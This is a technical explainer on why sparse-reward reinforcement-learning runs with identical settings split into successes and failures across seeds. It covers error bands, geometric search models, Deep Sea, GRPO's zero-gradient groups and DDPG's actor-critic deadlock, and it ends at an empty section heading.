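# Split outcomes across random seeds in sparse-reward reinforcement learning, and what average learning curves hide

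## Sparse rewards, training runs and random seeds

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts in an environment, occasionally receives a number that scores what it did (the reward), and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. In some tasks the reward comes only when the agent reaches a goal. If researchers train such an agent several times with the same settings but different random numbers, the results often fall into two groups. Some runs learn the task and the others finish at or near zero, so the average over all runs matches neither group.

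*A Learning Gap Between Neuroscience and Reinforcement Learning* (Wauthier, Mazzaglia and colleagues, 2021) adapts a T-shaped maze from neuroscience into a video-game maze shaped like a tilted E. The reward is randomly placed in the left or right branch. The agent can find out which by walking to a window and looking through it, but the way back closes once it enters a branch. On each attempt, the agent receives 1 if it reaches the reward and 0 otherwise.

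Wauthier and colleagues trained several algorithms on this maze, ten times each. One was PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard algorithm that shifts the agent's behaviour in small, limited steps toward whatever earned more reward. Averaged over the ten runs, the PPO agents reached the reward in 10% of attempts. But individual runs typically either stayed at 0% or jumped from 0% to around 50%, so Wauthier and colleagues interpreted the 10% average as eight runs that never learned to reach the reward and two that reached it about half the time.

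An agent that picked a branch at random would also succeed half the time. The two better runs had learned to walk into a branch, but their scores give no evidence that they had learned to look first. A reader can infer eight failures out of ten from the 10% average only if they already know that each run scored either 0% or 50%. Ten agents that each succeed one time in ten would produce the same average.

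### Agents, episodes and returns

An episode is one attempt at the task, from a starting position to the goal or a time limit. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode. Many researchers discount it, multiplying each reward by a number slightly below 1 for every step of delay. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) uses a simple maze as its running example, with a discount factor of 0.99 and a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. An agent that reaches the goal in 15 steps gets a return of about 0.86, and one that takes 200 steps gets about 0.13.

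The agent chooses actions according to its policy, which assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network either computes the policy or estimates the return each action will bring, and training changes the network's weights.

Exploration means trying actions other than the ones that currently look best. A common method is to have the agent act at random with some probability and take its preferred action otherwise. Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, start that probability at 1 and lower it to 0.1 over the first million frames of a video game. PPO instead draws each action from the probabilities in its own policy, so the variety of its early behaviour depends on its initial weights. In the E-maze, PPO's results improved drastically when Wauthier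 and colleagues switched its random initial weights to large orthogonal ones. They attributed the improvement to more diverse early behaviour.

### Sparse and dense rewards

A sparse reward is zero almost everywhere, and the agent receives it only when it reaches a goal or completes a task. A dense reward gives partial credit along the way, for instance for each move toward the goal. Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025), in *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, define reward density as the fraction of all possible transitions (a situation, an action, and the situation that follows) that give more than the usual base reward. Rewards are sparse when this fraction is above zero but far below 1. Molinghen and Lenaerts set no threshold between sparse and dense, so the fraction can be used to rank tasks by sparsity but not to classify them.

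Reward density is a poor guide to difficulty. Molinghen and Lenaerts show this with a map of 101 arrows, 3 of which lead to the goal, for a density of about 0.030. Disabling up to four of the unrewarded arrows raises the density slightly, to as much as 3/97 (about 0.031), but an agent moving at random then reaches the goal in a smaller share of its episodes. The agent's chance of reaching the reward at all matters more. *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* (2026) calls this chance the hitting probability and derives a model in which learning takes much longer when it is small.

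In the E-maze, the time limit keeps the hitting probability low. The shortest solution takes about 50 moves, and each episode allows 250. With no limit, an agent moving at random would reach the reward in half of its episodes. Wauthier and colleagues chose the 250-move limit partly to prevent that.

Some researchers use "sparse" more loosely. *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains an agent to bring a crystal into a target orientation. Its "sparse" reward subtracts 1 point for every step and adds 100 at the target. This reward is never zero, but it is sparse in the essential sense that it gives the agent no hint about direction. The agent learned more slowly than with a dense reward but reached the same level by the end of training.

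### Runs, seeds and budgets

A run is one training of one agent from scratch. The researcher stops it after a set number of steps or episodes, called the budget. A run fails if its success is below a stated threshold when the budget runs out. Patterson and colleagues prefer to set the budget in steps. Under a budget of episodes, an agent that wanders for 9,999 steps in its first episode gets far more experience than one that finds the goal in 100, which makes comparing them unfair. A learning curve plots a run's score against the steps or episodes so far. In the E-maze, each point on the curve is the share of the last 100 episodes in which the agent reached the reward.

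Runs with identical settings differ because training uses random numbers in several places. A computer produces these with a generator that starts from a given number, the seed, and the same seed always yields the same sequence. A new seed changes:

- the initial weights of the network;
- the exploratory actions;
- chance events in the environment, including where an episode starts;
- the minibatches, which are the small random samples of past experience from which some algorithms learn.

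Nagarajan and colleagues measured these influences by training a version of the algorithm DQN (deep Q-network) on the Atari game Breakout, letting one source of randomness vary at a time and holding the rest fixed. They did five runs for each source, and each source alone made final scores differ between runs. The standard deviation of those scores was 44% of their mean when only the initial weights varied, 17% for exploratory actions and 7% for minibatches. It was 38% for randomness in the game, but that test needed a different version of Breakout with much lower scores. Five runs are too few to rank the sources reliably, and Nagarajan and colleagues could not establish a statistical difference between the effects of initial weights and exploration.

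Fixing the seed often doesn't make a run repeatable on graphics processors (GPUs), where most training takes place. According to *Reproducibility* (2026), a page in the official documentation of the deep-learning library PyTorch, identical seeds do not guarantee identical results across software versions or machines, and some GPU operations vary even on one machine. Because of rounding, adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit of the sum, and a GPU adds many numbers in parallel, in an order that can change from one launch to the next. The difference would go unnoticed in most computing, but in reinforcement learning it can eventually lead the agent to take a different action, which changes its experience and then its weights. When Nagarajan and colleagues fixed every seed and let only the GPU arithmetic vary, the final scores still had a standard deviation of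 12% of their mean.

More recent measurements differ on how much runs with the same seed vary. Lin, Yeh and Kao (2026), in *Beyond Model Capacity*, trained PPO to pick Taiwanese stocks, and repeated runs of one seed covered 70% of the range of results from 100 different seeds. *GzDRL* (2026), a toolkit for training simulated robots, produced five runs with identical weights from one seed, while runs from different seeds varied by about 7%. *On the Design Space of Discrete Diffusion Online Adaptation for Molecular Optimization* (2026) reports that same-seed runs diverged, but by less than runs with different seeds. PyTorch has settings that force repeatable arithmetic, but they often slow it down.

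The unit for counting outcomes is therefore the run, not the seed value. "Ten seeds" in a paper means ten independent runs. A seed value such as 42 is not consistently good or bad if training with the same seed can succeed in one run and fail in another.

### The mean line and its band

Papers usually plot one line per algorithm with a shaded band around it. The line is the mean curve, the average of all runs at each point in training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) reported that three to ten runs were typical, mainly because of the computing time required. Five runs on each of some fifty Atari games took more than 1,000 days of GPU time. Small numbers of runs are still common. The crystal experiment, for example, has a mean line and a 95% band from five runs.

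The band may show the standard deviation, the standard error or a 95% confidence interval. The standard deviation measures how far individual runs lie from their mean, and it settles at a fixed value as runs accumulate. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs. It measures how uncertain the mean is and shrinks toward zero with more runs. A 95% confidence interval is a range constructed so that, if the whole experiment were repeated many times, 95% of such ranges would contain the true mean. *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) uses the common formula, the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. With few runs the multiplier should be larger, and Patterson and colleagues give 2.26 for ten runs and 4.30 for three.

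The E-maze shows how much the choice matters. In round numbers, eight PPO runs were at 0% and two were at 50%. The mean is 10%, the standard deviation is about 21 points and the standard error is about 6.7 points.

| What the band stands for | Where it lies |
|---|---|
| Lowest to highest run | 0% to 50% |
| Mean ± standard deviation | −11% to 31% |
| Mean ± standard error | 3% to 17% |
| 95% confidence interval for the mean | −5% to 25% |

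Wauthier and colleagues drew the band from the lowest run to the highest, which is the only one of the four bands that reaches the successful runs. The standard-error band contains no run. Two of the bands extend below zero, which is impossible for a success rate. Under a conference checklist reproduced in *Focal Reward* (2026), authors should avoid such impossible values and make clear whether a bar is a standard deviation or a standard error. More runs would not solve the problem of a band that contains no run. With a hundred runs, eighty at 0% and twenty at 50%, the confidence interval would narrow to about 6% to 14%, a range that contains none of them.

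Some error bands show variation across repeated evaluations rather than across training runs. *Focal Reward* averages its main results over repeated evaluations and, because of the expense, does not repeat all of its training with several seeds. Such a band can be narrow even if the next training run would have failed.

A narrow band from a handful of runs can also be due to luck. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, the confidence interval on two tasks was wider with 20 runs than with 3, because the first three runs happened to have similar results and the next 17 had different ones.

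With only five runs, a paper can easily print every score. *PPO vs. SAC* (2026) does this for a two-armed space robot. PPO's five runs had success rates of 10, 1, 3, 14 and 9%, so all of them did similarly badly. Their mean was 7.4%, close to PPO's 10% in the E-maze, and a reader who saw only the two means would mistake the two results for the same kind of failure.

### Split scores and heavy tails

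Final scores that fall into two separate groups are split outcomes; statisticians call the distribution bimodal. A textbook case comes from Patterson and colleagues, who trained 1,000 DQN agents on Mountain Car, a task in which an underpowered car must rock its way up a hill. The mean return was about −425. Most agents, though, ended near −450 and a smaller group near −250. In Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, PPO split in a similar way on a pendulum task, with 30% of 100 runs failing. A band of one standard deviation around the mean did not reach the failed group. (Their score for a run is its average over the whole of training, not its final level.)

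A heavy-tailed distribution has one main group, plus extreme values that are much more common than under a bell curve, where only about 3 results in 1,000 lie more than three standard deviations from the mean. The returns of the stock-picking agents of Lin and colleagues look more like this. Half of the 100 runs returned less than 190% over the test period, while two extreme runs, which don't form a second group, returned 1,128% and 2,222%.

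With few runs, it is easy to confuse outcomes that split into two groups with outcomes that have a long tail. On the PuddleWorld task, Patterson and colleagues found a long tail in which roughly 5% of DQN runs did very badly. A set of ten runs will miss that tail about 60% of the time (0.95 to the tenth power), and if it includes one bad run, that run could look like a small second group. The share of runs in each group is a sensible summary when outcomes split, but a long tail may have no natural cutoff between groups, and much of the information is in how extreme the scores are.

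### Finding the reward and learning to obtain it

Under a sparse reward, a run has to get through two stages. First, the agent has to find the reward. Until it does, every episode returns 0, and the returns give no basis for preferring one action to another. Because the search depends heavily on chance, runs finish this stage at very different times, and some don't finish it within the training budget. Second, the agent has to turn a few lucky episodes into a policy that succeeds most of the time.

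By this measure, none of the ten PPO runs in the E-maze completed both stages. Eight never learned to reach the reward, and the other two learned to reach it but stayed near the level of a blind guess.

*Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports results for a video-generating model that earned a reward of 1 for a solved puzzle and 0 otherwise. On mazes, 1,000 training steps raised its success rate from 66.1% to 72.9%. On FlowFree, a harder puzzle, its success rate started at 2.4% and ended at 2.5%. The model barely improved on FlowFree even though it earned the reward on about one attempt in forty at the start.

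## How the search for a first reward divides the runs

Chance alone can divide identical runs into two groups. Suppose that an agent learns nothing useful before its first reward, so that every episode finds the reward with the same probability p, whatever happened in earlier episodes. A run then goes B episodes without a reward with probability (1 − p)^B. The share of runs that find the reward within a budget of B episodes is

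1 − (1 − p)^B.

The number of episodes a run takes to find its first reward follows a geometric distribution with mean 1/p, where p is the chance of finding the reward in any one episode. The standard deviation is nearly as large as the mean, so search times vary widely. With p = 1/1,000, the average search takes 1,000 episodes, but one run in twenty succeeds within about 50, and one in twenty needs about 3,000 or more. The expected remaining time stays the same however long a run has already searched, so after 5,000 episodes without a reward, the run still needs another 1,000 on average.

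### Deep Sea

*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes a task called Deep Sea in which p is easy to calculate. A diver starts in the top left cell of a grid with N rows and N columns, sinks one row per step, and moves left or right each time. The treasure is in the bottom right corner, and only a diver who moves right N times in a row collects it. Each move to the right subtracts 0.01/N from the return and the treasure adds 1, so the best possible return is 0.99. The action that moves the diver right differs from cell to cell, so an agent can't solve the task by repeating one action.

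An agent that moves at random makes N correct moves in a row with probability 2^−N. The formula then gives these shares:

| Rows (N) | Average search, in episodes | Runs that find the treasure within 1,000 episodes | Within 10,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 62% | over 99.9% |
| 12 | 4,096 | 22% | 91% |
| 14 | 16,384 | 6% | 46% |
| 16 | 65,536 | 1.5% | 14% |
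| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.1% | 1% |

Every added row halves p, and doubling the budget makes up for one row. For any reasonably large budget, between 5% and 95% of runs find the treasure in a band of about six depths. With 1,000 episodes, the band runs from 9 to 14 rows. Nearly all runs succeed on shallower grids and fail on deeper ones. A researcher who trains ten identical agents will usually see a mixed result only inside the band.

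*Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) provides a direct test of the formula, using agents that act at random and never learn. Luo ran 100 of these agents at each depth, for 12,000 episodes each. All 100 found the reward at depth 12, 75 at depth 14 and 32 at depth 16. With p = 2^−N, the formula predicts 95, 52 and 17, which is clearly too low. With p = 2^−(N−1), it predicts 99.7, 77 and 31, a close match, so Luo's version of the grid probably requires one fewer correct move. The geometric model fits these results well, but miscounting the required moves by one changes p by a factor of two.

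### When the final scores split

When some runs find the reward and others don't, their scores split into two clean groups only if learning after the first reward is fast relative to the episode budget. In the 10-row grid with 1,000 episodes, 38% of runs never find the treasure. If an agent needs another 50 episodes to master the task after finding the treasure, 60% of runs finish learning and only 2% run out of episodes partway, so the scores form two clear groups. If it needs another 500, only 39% finish and 24% run out partway, so many scores are at zero and the rest are spread out above it.

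*Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026) reports both stages for a variant of DQN on a 20-row grid. Its ten runs first found the treasure at episode 397 on average, with a standard deviation of 154, and settled on a successful policy by about episode 602. They lost a total return of about 418 to mistakes. Each failed episode loses about 0.99, so the runs failed only about 25 more times, on average, after the first find. All ten succeeded because they had 10,000 episodes. If training had stopped at episode 400, some runs would very likely have found the treasure and others would not. In a second version, which lacked the prior belief that makes unvisited states look promising, none of ten runs found the treasure. Random search would be expected to give the same result, since it succeeds in only 1% of runs.

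Agents can be slow to learn from a first reward. *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) records when agents reached a sparse reward for the first, second and third time. In DoorKey, a grid puzzle, agents with a bonus for varied behaviour found the reward sooner than agents with a curiosity bonus, but took longer to reach it a third time. Some agents find the reward and never learn to reach it reliably. At depth 14, 12 of Luo's 15 runs of A2C, a standard algorithm, found the reward, but the final success rate was zero.

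### Runs with different chances

So far every run has had the same p. Real runs start with different weights, which give each agent different early behavior and probably a different p. The theory in *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* suggests that these differences can be very large. In its model, an agent picks a series of velocities and earns a high reward only if it ends close to a target. Learning time grows roughly with the exponential of the squared distance between the target and the agent's initial endpoint. An agent whose initial endpoint is four target widths away needs about 15 times as long as one whose endpoint is three widths away. The width here includes the spread of the agent's exploration. The model follows the average weight update and leaves out luck, so its agents differ only in their initial endpoints.

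A gamma distribution, which covers the positive numbers and can be strongly skewed, is a convenient way to add such differences to the geometric model. If p varies between runs with shape a and mean a/b, the share of runs still searching after t episodes is about

(1 + t/b)^−a.

This share falls as a power of t, much more slowly than the exponential decline under a common p. With a = 1 and b = 1,000, which keeps the mean of p at 1/1,000, 9% of runs are still searching after 10,000 episodes, against 0.005% when all runs share the same p. The average search time is infinite whenever a is 1 or less. A sample average from such runs never converges, because occasionally a new run takes longer than all the others combined.

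Differences between runs can also make it look as if each run's chance of finding the reward is shrinking. Runs with a large p find the reward early, so the average p of those still searching falls. In the example, this average drops from 1/1,000 at the start to 1/10,000 after 9,000 episodes, although no run's own p has changed.

### "Not yet" and "never"

An agent's chance can also shrink because of what it learns. *Space-sampled Value Decay* (2026) points out how this happens in Deep Sea. Until the agent finds the treasure, moves to the right have only ever cost it something, so moving left looks best everywhere. Consider an agent that has learned this lesson and takes a random action with probability ε. It moves right with probability ε/2 per step and finds the treasure with probability (ε/2)^N. On a 10-row grid:

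- with ε = 1, it succeeds in 1 episode out of 1,024;
- with ε = 0.5, in about 1 out of a million;
- with ε = 0.1, in about 1 out of 10 trillion.

If a DQN agent misses the treasure early on, before its ε has fallen, it has almost no chance later.

Some experimental evidence suggests that learning agents can search worse than random ones. At depth 12, where all 100 random agents found the reward, Luo also trained 15 agents with Disco103, a learning rule found by an automated search for better algorithms. Only 11 found the reward. Four misses would be practically impossible at the random agents' success rate, so these agents must have had a lower p, either from the start or because of their training. A2C found the reward in all 15 runs.

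If a run still searching for the reward has chance p_t of finding it in episode t, the share of runs that never find it is the product of (1 − p_t) over all episodes. For small chances this is about e^−S, where S is the sum of all the p_t. Every run eventually succeeds if and only if S is infinite. With p_t = 0.01 × 0.99^t, for example, S is 1 and about 37% of runs never find the reward. Nearly all of the successes come early, and fewer than 1% of the runs still searching at episode 500 will ever succeed.

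The three versions of the model predict different things for the share of runs that still have no reward:

| Model | After 1,000 episodes | After 2,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same p = 0.001 in every run | 37% | 14% | 0.005% |
| p differs between runs (gamma, mean 0.001) | 50% | 33% | 9% |
| p shrinks (0.01 × 0.99^t) | 37% | 37% | 37% |

An experiment that stops at 1,000 episodes can't distinguish the first model from the third, because both leave 37% of runs at zero. Training those runs for another 1,000 episodes would separate the two models, since the runs could still find the reward under the first model, but almost none ever will under the third.

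Osband and colleagues make the same distinction between exploration methods. In their version of Deep Sea, the chest is equally likely to hold a treasure or a bomb, so an agent that only maximizes its expected return has no reason to accept the penalty for moving toward it, and its expected learning time is infinite. An agent that adds random actions to such a policy needs on the order of 2^N episodes. An agent that assumes the best about anything it hasn't tried needs at most N, because in each episode it learns the correct move in at least one more cell on the way to the chest.

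When the number of training episodes is limited, the distinction between a run that hasn't found the reward yet and one that never will is partly practical. An agent whose ε stays at 0.1 will find the treasure eventually, but on a 10-row grid it may need 10 trillion episodes.

### How far better exploration goes

*Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) turned Deep Sea into a benchmark with 10 to 50 rows and 10,000 episodes. On most of these grids, random search would almost always fail. DQN and A2C did badly, as expected, but Bootstrapped DQN did well. It trains several value estimates on different samples of the agent's experience and follows one of them for a whole episode, so the agent can stick to an untested plan for many steps instead of changing direction at random.

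Adding noise to the weight updates is another way to get persistent exploration. In *Langevin DQN*, Dwaracherla and Van Roy (2020) did this and compared the result with ordinary DQN on grids of 10 to 20 rows, with five runs of 5,000 episodes at each depth. Ordinary DQN did much worse, even after they tuned its ε and its number of updates per step. The noisy version solved deeper grids when it made more updates, and its median learning time on the 10-row grid fell to as little as 90 episodes.

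O'Donoghue (2023) reports the largest gain, in *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization*. A plain actor-critic agent, which trains one network output to choose actions and another to estimate returns, could not solve grids deeper than about 14 rows within 100,000 episodes. A random agent would find the treasure within that budget in 78% of runs even at 16 rows, so learning apparently did not help the search. O'Donoghue's method trains ten reward predictors, treats their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty, and converts that uncertainty into extra value. Its learning time grew roughly with the square of the depth. On a 250-row grid, where random search would take about 10^75 episodes, 99 of 100 runs reached the treasure within a million episodes. The plain agent was trained on the same prediction task, so that task's side effects on the network can't explain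 the difference.

On a 100-row grid, O'Donoghue added replay, which lets the agent learn from stored experience. The agents found the goal sooner and needed fewer episodes to return to it consistently, but only 93 of 100 runs reached it, compared with 99 without replay.

Adding steps to a task makes the search exponentially harder only when it shrinks the share of action sequences that reach the reward. In Deep Sea, exactly one sequence out of 2^N succeeds, so each added step halves that share. *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* presents a model in which the number of steps has almost no effect on how long the agent takes to reach the target, because only the sum of the moves matters and many different sequences end in the same place. Extra steps only add a shorter phase in which the agent straightens its path. Better exploration also helps in this model.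 If the agent matches its exploration noise to its distance from the target, learning time grows with the cube of that distance instead of exponentially. These results depend on a simple agent with separate parameters for every time step, so they may not carry over to a network that chooses all of the actions.

### Resetting an episode

An agent that has wandered far from the goal may do better to go back to the start. Zhou, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2026), in *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search*, tested this by returning the agent to the start with a small fixed probability at every training step. Unlike restarting a whole run with new weights, this lets the agent keep everything it has learned.

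One experiment trained 2,048 DQN agents at each reset probability on a version of Mountain Car with a wider valley, where the car can get lost on the far side, and a reward of 1 only at the top of the hill. A test then measured the share of agents that could reach the top within 200 steps. With moderate resetting, this share rose earlier and stayed higher than without resets. The agents also reached the goal more often during training, so the resets seem to have helped mainly with the search. Very frequent resets hurt, because the car needs time to build momentum.

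The benefit disappeared when the search was easy. Resets made no difference in the ordinary valley, where agents found the top without help. They also did not help in the wide valley when Zhou and colleagues subtracted 1 point per step, which gave the agent some feedback before it reached the goal.

Resets can also speed up the second stage. On a large open grid, moderate resetting sped up learning more than it sped up a randomly moving agent's search. Resets cut out long detours, so the agent needed fewer successful episodes to carry information about the reward back to its starting point.

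### Language models that never succeed

Language models face the same kind of search when researchers train them on problems with a right or wrong answer. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used algorithm, the model makes several attempts at each prompt, for instance eight. A program scores each attempt 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and GRPO subtracts the group's average from every score. Training then makes attempts above the average more likely and attempts below it less likely. If all eight fail, every score equals the average, so the prompt contributes no gradient from the reward.

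*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proves that a group of attempts gives no gradient when all of them fail. It puts the probability of this at (1 − p)^G for G independent attempts, each with success rate p. This is the geometric model again, with attempts in place of episodes. At a success rate of 10%, 43% of groups of eight contain no success, and at a rate of 1%, 92% contain none. A group in which every attempt succeeds gives no gradient either, but by then the model has little left to learn from that prompt.

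Changing the algorithm doesn't necessarily help. According to *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a prompt without a correct attempt gives no gradient under GRPO, REINFORCE, RLOO or the paper's own method, MaxRL. But MaxRL puts more weight on hard prompts, and in the paper's experiments the model found at least one correct answer for a larger share of them.

In language model training, the split can appear between prompts within a single run. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training on 64,000 prompts with eight attempts per prompt at each step. For many prompts, the model never produced a correct answer, and a weaker model had more such prompts. Unlike separate runs of Deep Sea, these searches share one network, so practice on an easy prompt can raise the chance of success on a hard one.

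In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) studied a graph-search task that their model initially never solved. Methods that used denser rewards, encouraged diverse answers or improved credit assignment all failed. Adding easier examples to the training set worked, with no change to the algorithm.

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a run whose reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps because the task was far beyond the model's ability. Starting with an easier task fixed the problem. In another case, a limit of 256 tokens cut off every answer to an arithmetic puzzle before the end, so the model had no chance of solving it. When the limit was raised to 1,024 tokens, the reward rose to 2.96 out of about 3.

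A reward of zero doesn't prove that a run has stalled, though. Verma nearly stopped training a 32-billion-parameter model that scored zero on 70% of its training steps but was learning steadily from the others. Verma recommends tracking the share of groups whose attempts all get the same score, and how many of those groups contain only wrong attempts.

The evidence on partial credit is mixed. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained a model to write programs, and training failed when the only reward was for passing every test. The model began to improve when it was rewarded for the fraction of tests passed, though fewer than 1% of its programs passed them all during this phase. Progress soon levelled off, so the successful recipe used partial credit only as a warm-up before switching to the all-or-nothing reward. The denser rewards that Prakash and Buvanesh tried on graph search had no such effect.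 Partial credit probably helps only if the model can already earn some of it and if earning more brings the model closer to a full solution.

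## Why a run can meet the reward and still fail

An agent can find the reward and still fail to learn from it. In *Exploring Restart Distributions* (2018), Tavakoli, Levdik and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to throw a ball into a goal region. The agent received 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss, minus a small penalty for the force it used. Only about 10% of runs had a hit within the first 50,000 steps, and they kept only those runs. Ordinary PPO still learned nothing useful in 80% of its 42 runs, and in the rest its success rate ended just under 50%.

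PPO trains briefly on each batch of experience and then discards it, so a single lucky throw has little influence on the network. Tavakoli and colleagues also tested a version that stored the agent's best episodes and sometimes started a new attempt from a point along one of them. About 10% of the training steps came from these restarts. All 42 runs of this version learned, again to just under 50%. The rare hits were enough to learn from once the agent could revisit them, but the method requires a simulator that can return to any earlier state.

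The experiment doesn't show what went wrong inside the failed runs. Other researchers have looked inside stuck agents and found several different faults.

### A deadlock between actor and critic

In *The Problem with DDPG*, Matheron, Perrin and Sigaud (2019) studied failures on a task so simple that every run should succeed. The agent starts at position 0 on a line, and each action moves it up to 0.1 left or right. Any move that ends below zero earns a reward of 1 and finishes the episode, so any first step to the left succeeds. An episode lasts at most 50 steps.

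The algorithm was DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), which trains two networks. The actor gives one action π(s) for each position s. The critic estimates Q(s, a), the return from taking action a at position s and following the actor from then on. Training adjusts the critic toward the target

r + γQ(s′, π(s′)),

where r is the reward, s′ is the next position and γ is the discount factor. If the episode has ended, the target is just r. Training also adjusts the actor in whatever direction increases Q, using the slope of the critic at the actor's own action. The agent explores by adding noise to its actions.

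With DDPG's usual noise, 94% of 10,000 seeds succeeded. This noise starts each episode at zero and builds up gradually, so the agent explores little in the first few steps, when it is closest to the reward. Matheron and colleagues replaced it with a rule that made the agent take a completely random action 10% of the time. This gave every episode at least a 5% chance of success on its first step, whatever the actor had learned, but about 1% of seeds still failed after 100,000 steps.

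In every failed run, the actor moved right at full speed from every position. These runs kept receiving rewards, because the random actions sometimes took the agent left. After each failed episode, DDPG trained on 5,000 samples from its stored experience, and about six of them contained a reward. The reward had no effect because of a deadlock that develops in four steps:

1. **The actor drifts.** Before the first reward, the critic has nothing useful to teach, but its slope is not exactly zero and the actor follows it. In a version of the task without any reward, the actor quickly reached full speed left or full speed right in each of ten seeds.
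2. **The critic becomes flat.** Suppose the actor has drifted to the right. A stored move that crosses zero has a target of 1. For any other move, the target depends on what the actor would do next, and since it would keep moving right, the target is 0. The critic therefore learns a cliff, with a value of 1 where s + a is below zero and 0 everywhere else.
3. **The gradient vanishes.** The actor's action, 0.1, is on the flat part of the critic. The slope there is zero, so the actor stops changing. The higher values for moves to the left don't matter, because the update uses only the slope at the actor's current action.
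4. **Rewarded samples change nothing.** The critic already predicts them correctly. The actor's update takes only the position from each sample and ignores the action and the reward.

Matheron and colleagues tested the last step by switching to optimal behavior after 20,000 steps. The stuck runs did not recover, even though all their new experience came from successful behavior.

Early rewards prevented the deadlock. In 63% of runs, the agent found the reward within the first 50 steps, and all of these runs succeeded. The success rate was 96% when the first reward came after step 50, and 87% when it had not come in the first 1,600 steps. Matheron and colleagues explain that an early reward gives the critic a useful slope before the actor has drifted too far.

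A late first reward is also partly a result of the drift. An actor that drifts left collects the reward almost immediately, so a run with no reward after 1,600 steps has almost certainly drifted right. Under the 5% rule, at most 19% (0.95 to the power 32) of right-drifting runs would go 32 full episodes without a reward. The 87% figure therefore covers runs that had mostly drifted the wrong way, and most of those runs recovered.

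Overall, about half of the actors drifted right, but only 1% of runs failed. A neural network can't represent a perfectly sharp jump between the low and high values, so it usually learns a slope that leads the actor back to the left. In a failed run that Matheron and colleagues examined, the critic had formed a dip between the actor's action and the rewarded ones. The actor was on a small local peak, so every small change to its action lowered the predicted value.

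The proof shows that neither update changes anything in the ideal case, where the critic is an exact cliff and the actor always moves right. Matheron and colleagues also prove that, in any deterministic task that gives a sparse reward only at the end of an episode, the true value function of a fixed policy has zero slope wherever its slope is defined. They assume that a neural critic converges to that function. The proofs establish that a deadlock can exist, but its frequency has to be measured, and the 1% figure applies only to the task where it was measured.

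Changing the actor's update removed the problem. One version of DDPG sampled 100 actions and trained the actor to imitate the one with the highest predicted value. It quickly reached 100% success. So did SAC (soft actor-critic), which draws its actions at random from a learned distribution and gets a bonus for keeping that distribution broad. TD3, a popular successor to DDPG, uses the same kind of actor and critic updates, so the analysis also applies to it.

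The evidence from larger tasks is less clear. Matheron and colleagues also trained a simulated two-legged runner that earned a reward only above a certain speed. Over six seeds, the version that sampled actions did better than ordinary DDPG. They then let a well-trained policy control every twentieth episode to guarantee a supply of good experience. DDPG improved a lot but still didn't fully solve the task. They could not determine how much of the remaining gap came from the deadlock and how much from DDPG's other known weaknesses.

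### Actions stuck at their limits

The actor's gradient is the product of two factors: how the critic's value changes with the action, and how the action changes with the actor's weights. In the deadlock, the first factor is zero. *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* (Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger, 2021) reports runs in which the second factor was close to zero.

In one study of DrQ-v2, a relative of DDPG that learns to control simulated robots from images, researchers chose the five tasks with the highest relative variance and trained 40 seeds on each for 1,000 episodes. In the walker task, where a two-legged robot learns to walk, several runs had made no progress by episode 500, and most of these never did. The mean score was 769, with a standard deviation of 350. If a fifth of the runs scored 0 and the rest scored 960, the mean would be 768 and the standard deviation 384, so a few complete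 failures could account for nearly all of the spread.

The actor in DrQ-v2 passes its raw output through tanh, which compresses any number into the range from −1 to 1. The slope of tanh is 1 − tanh², so only about 2% of the gradient gets through when the action is 0.99, and only 0.2% when it is 0.999. In the failed runs, the average size of the actions stayed near 1 throughout training. All of the runs seem to have started in this state, but most escaped. The stuck agents still collected varied experience, because DrQ-v2 adds its exploration noise after the tanh, but they could hardly learn from it.

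#### Were the initial weights to blame?

Bjorck and colleagues found little evidence that runs fail because of bad starting weights or an unlucky first batch of experience. They trained pairs of runs that shared both but differed in the rest of their randomness. If the starting conditions decided the outcome, two runs in a pair would tend to succeed or fail together, but the correlation between their scores was close to zero on all five tasks.

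With only ten pairs per task, a single correlation can easily be as far from zero as 0.6 by chance, so the test can't rule out a modest effect. But the correlations were small on every task, which is good evidence against the idea that the initial weights largely determine which runs fail.

In an experiment by Nagarajan and colleagues, changing only the initial weights made DQN's scores vary widely. This is compatible with the result above if training amplifies small differences. Changing either the initial weights or the order of minibatches would then change the outcome, and no set of weights would be reliably good. The two experiments also used different algorithms and tasks.

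Bjorck and colleagues found little support for two other explanations. The first was that the tasks reward only a very precise policy, which some runs never find. But a trained agent's score declined only gradually as they replaced more of its actions with random ones. The second was that the failed runs had not learned to extract useful information from the images. Starting runs with the image-processing layers of a successful run barely changed the average standard deviation, from 181 to 174.

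#### Normalization and other fixes

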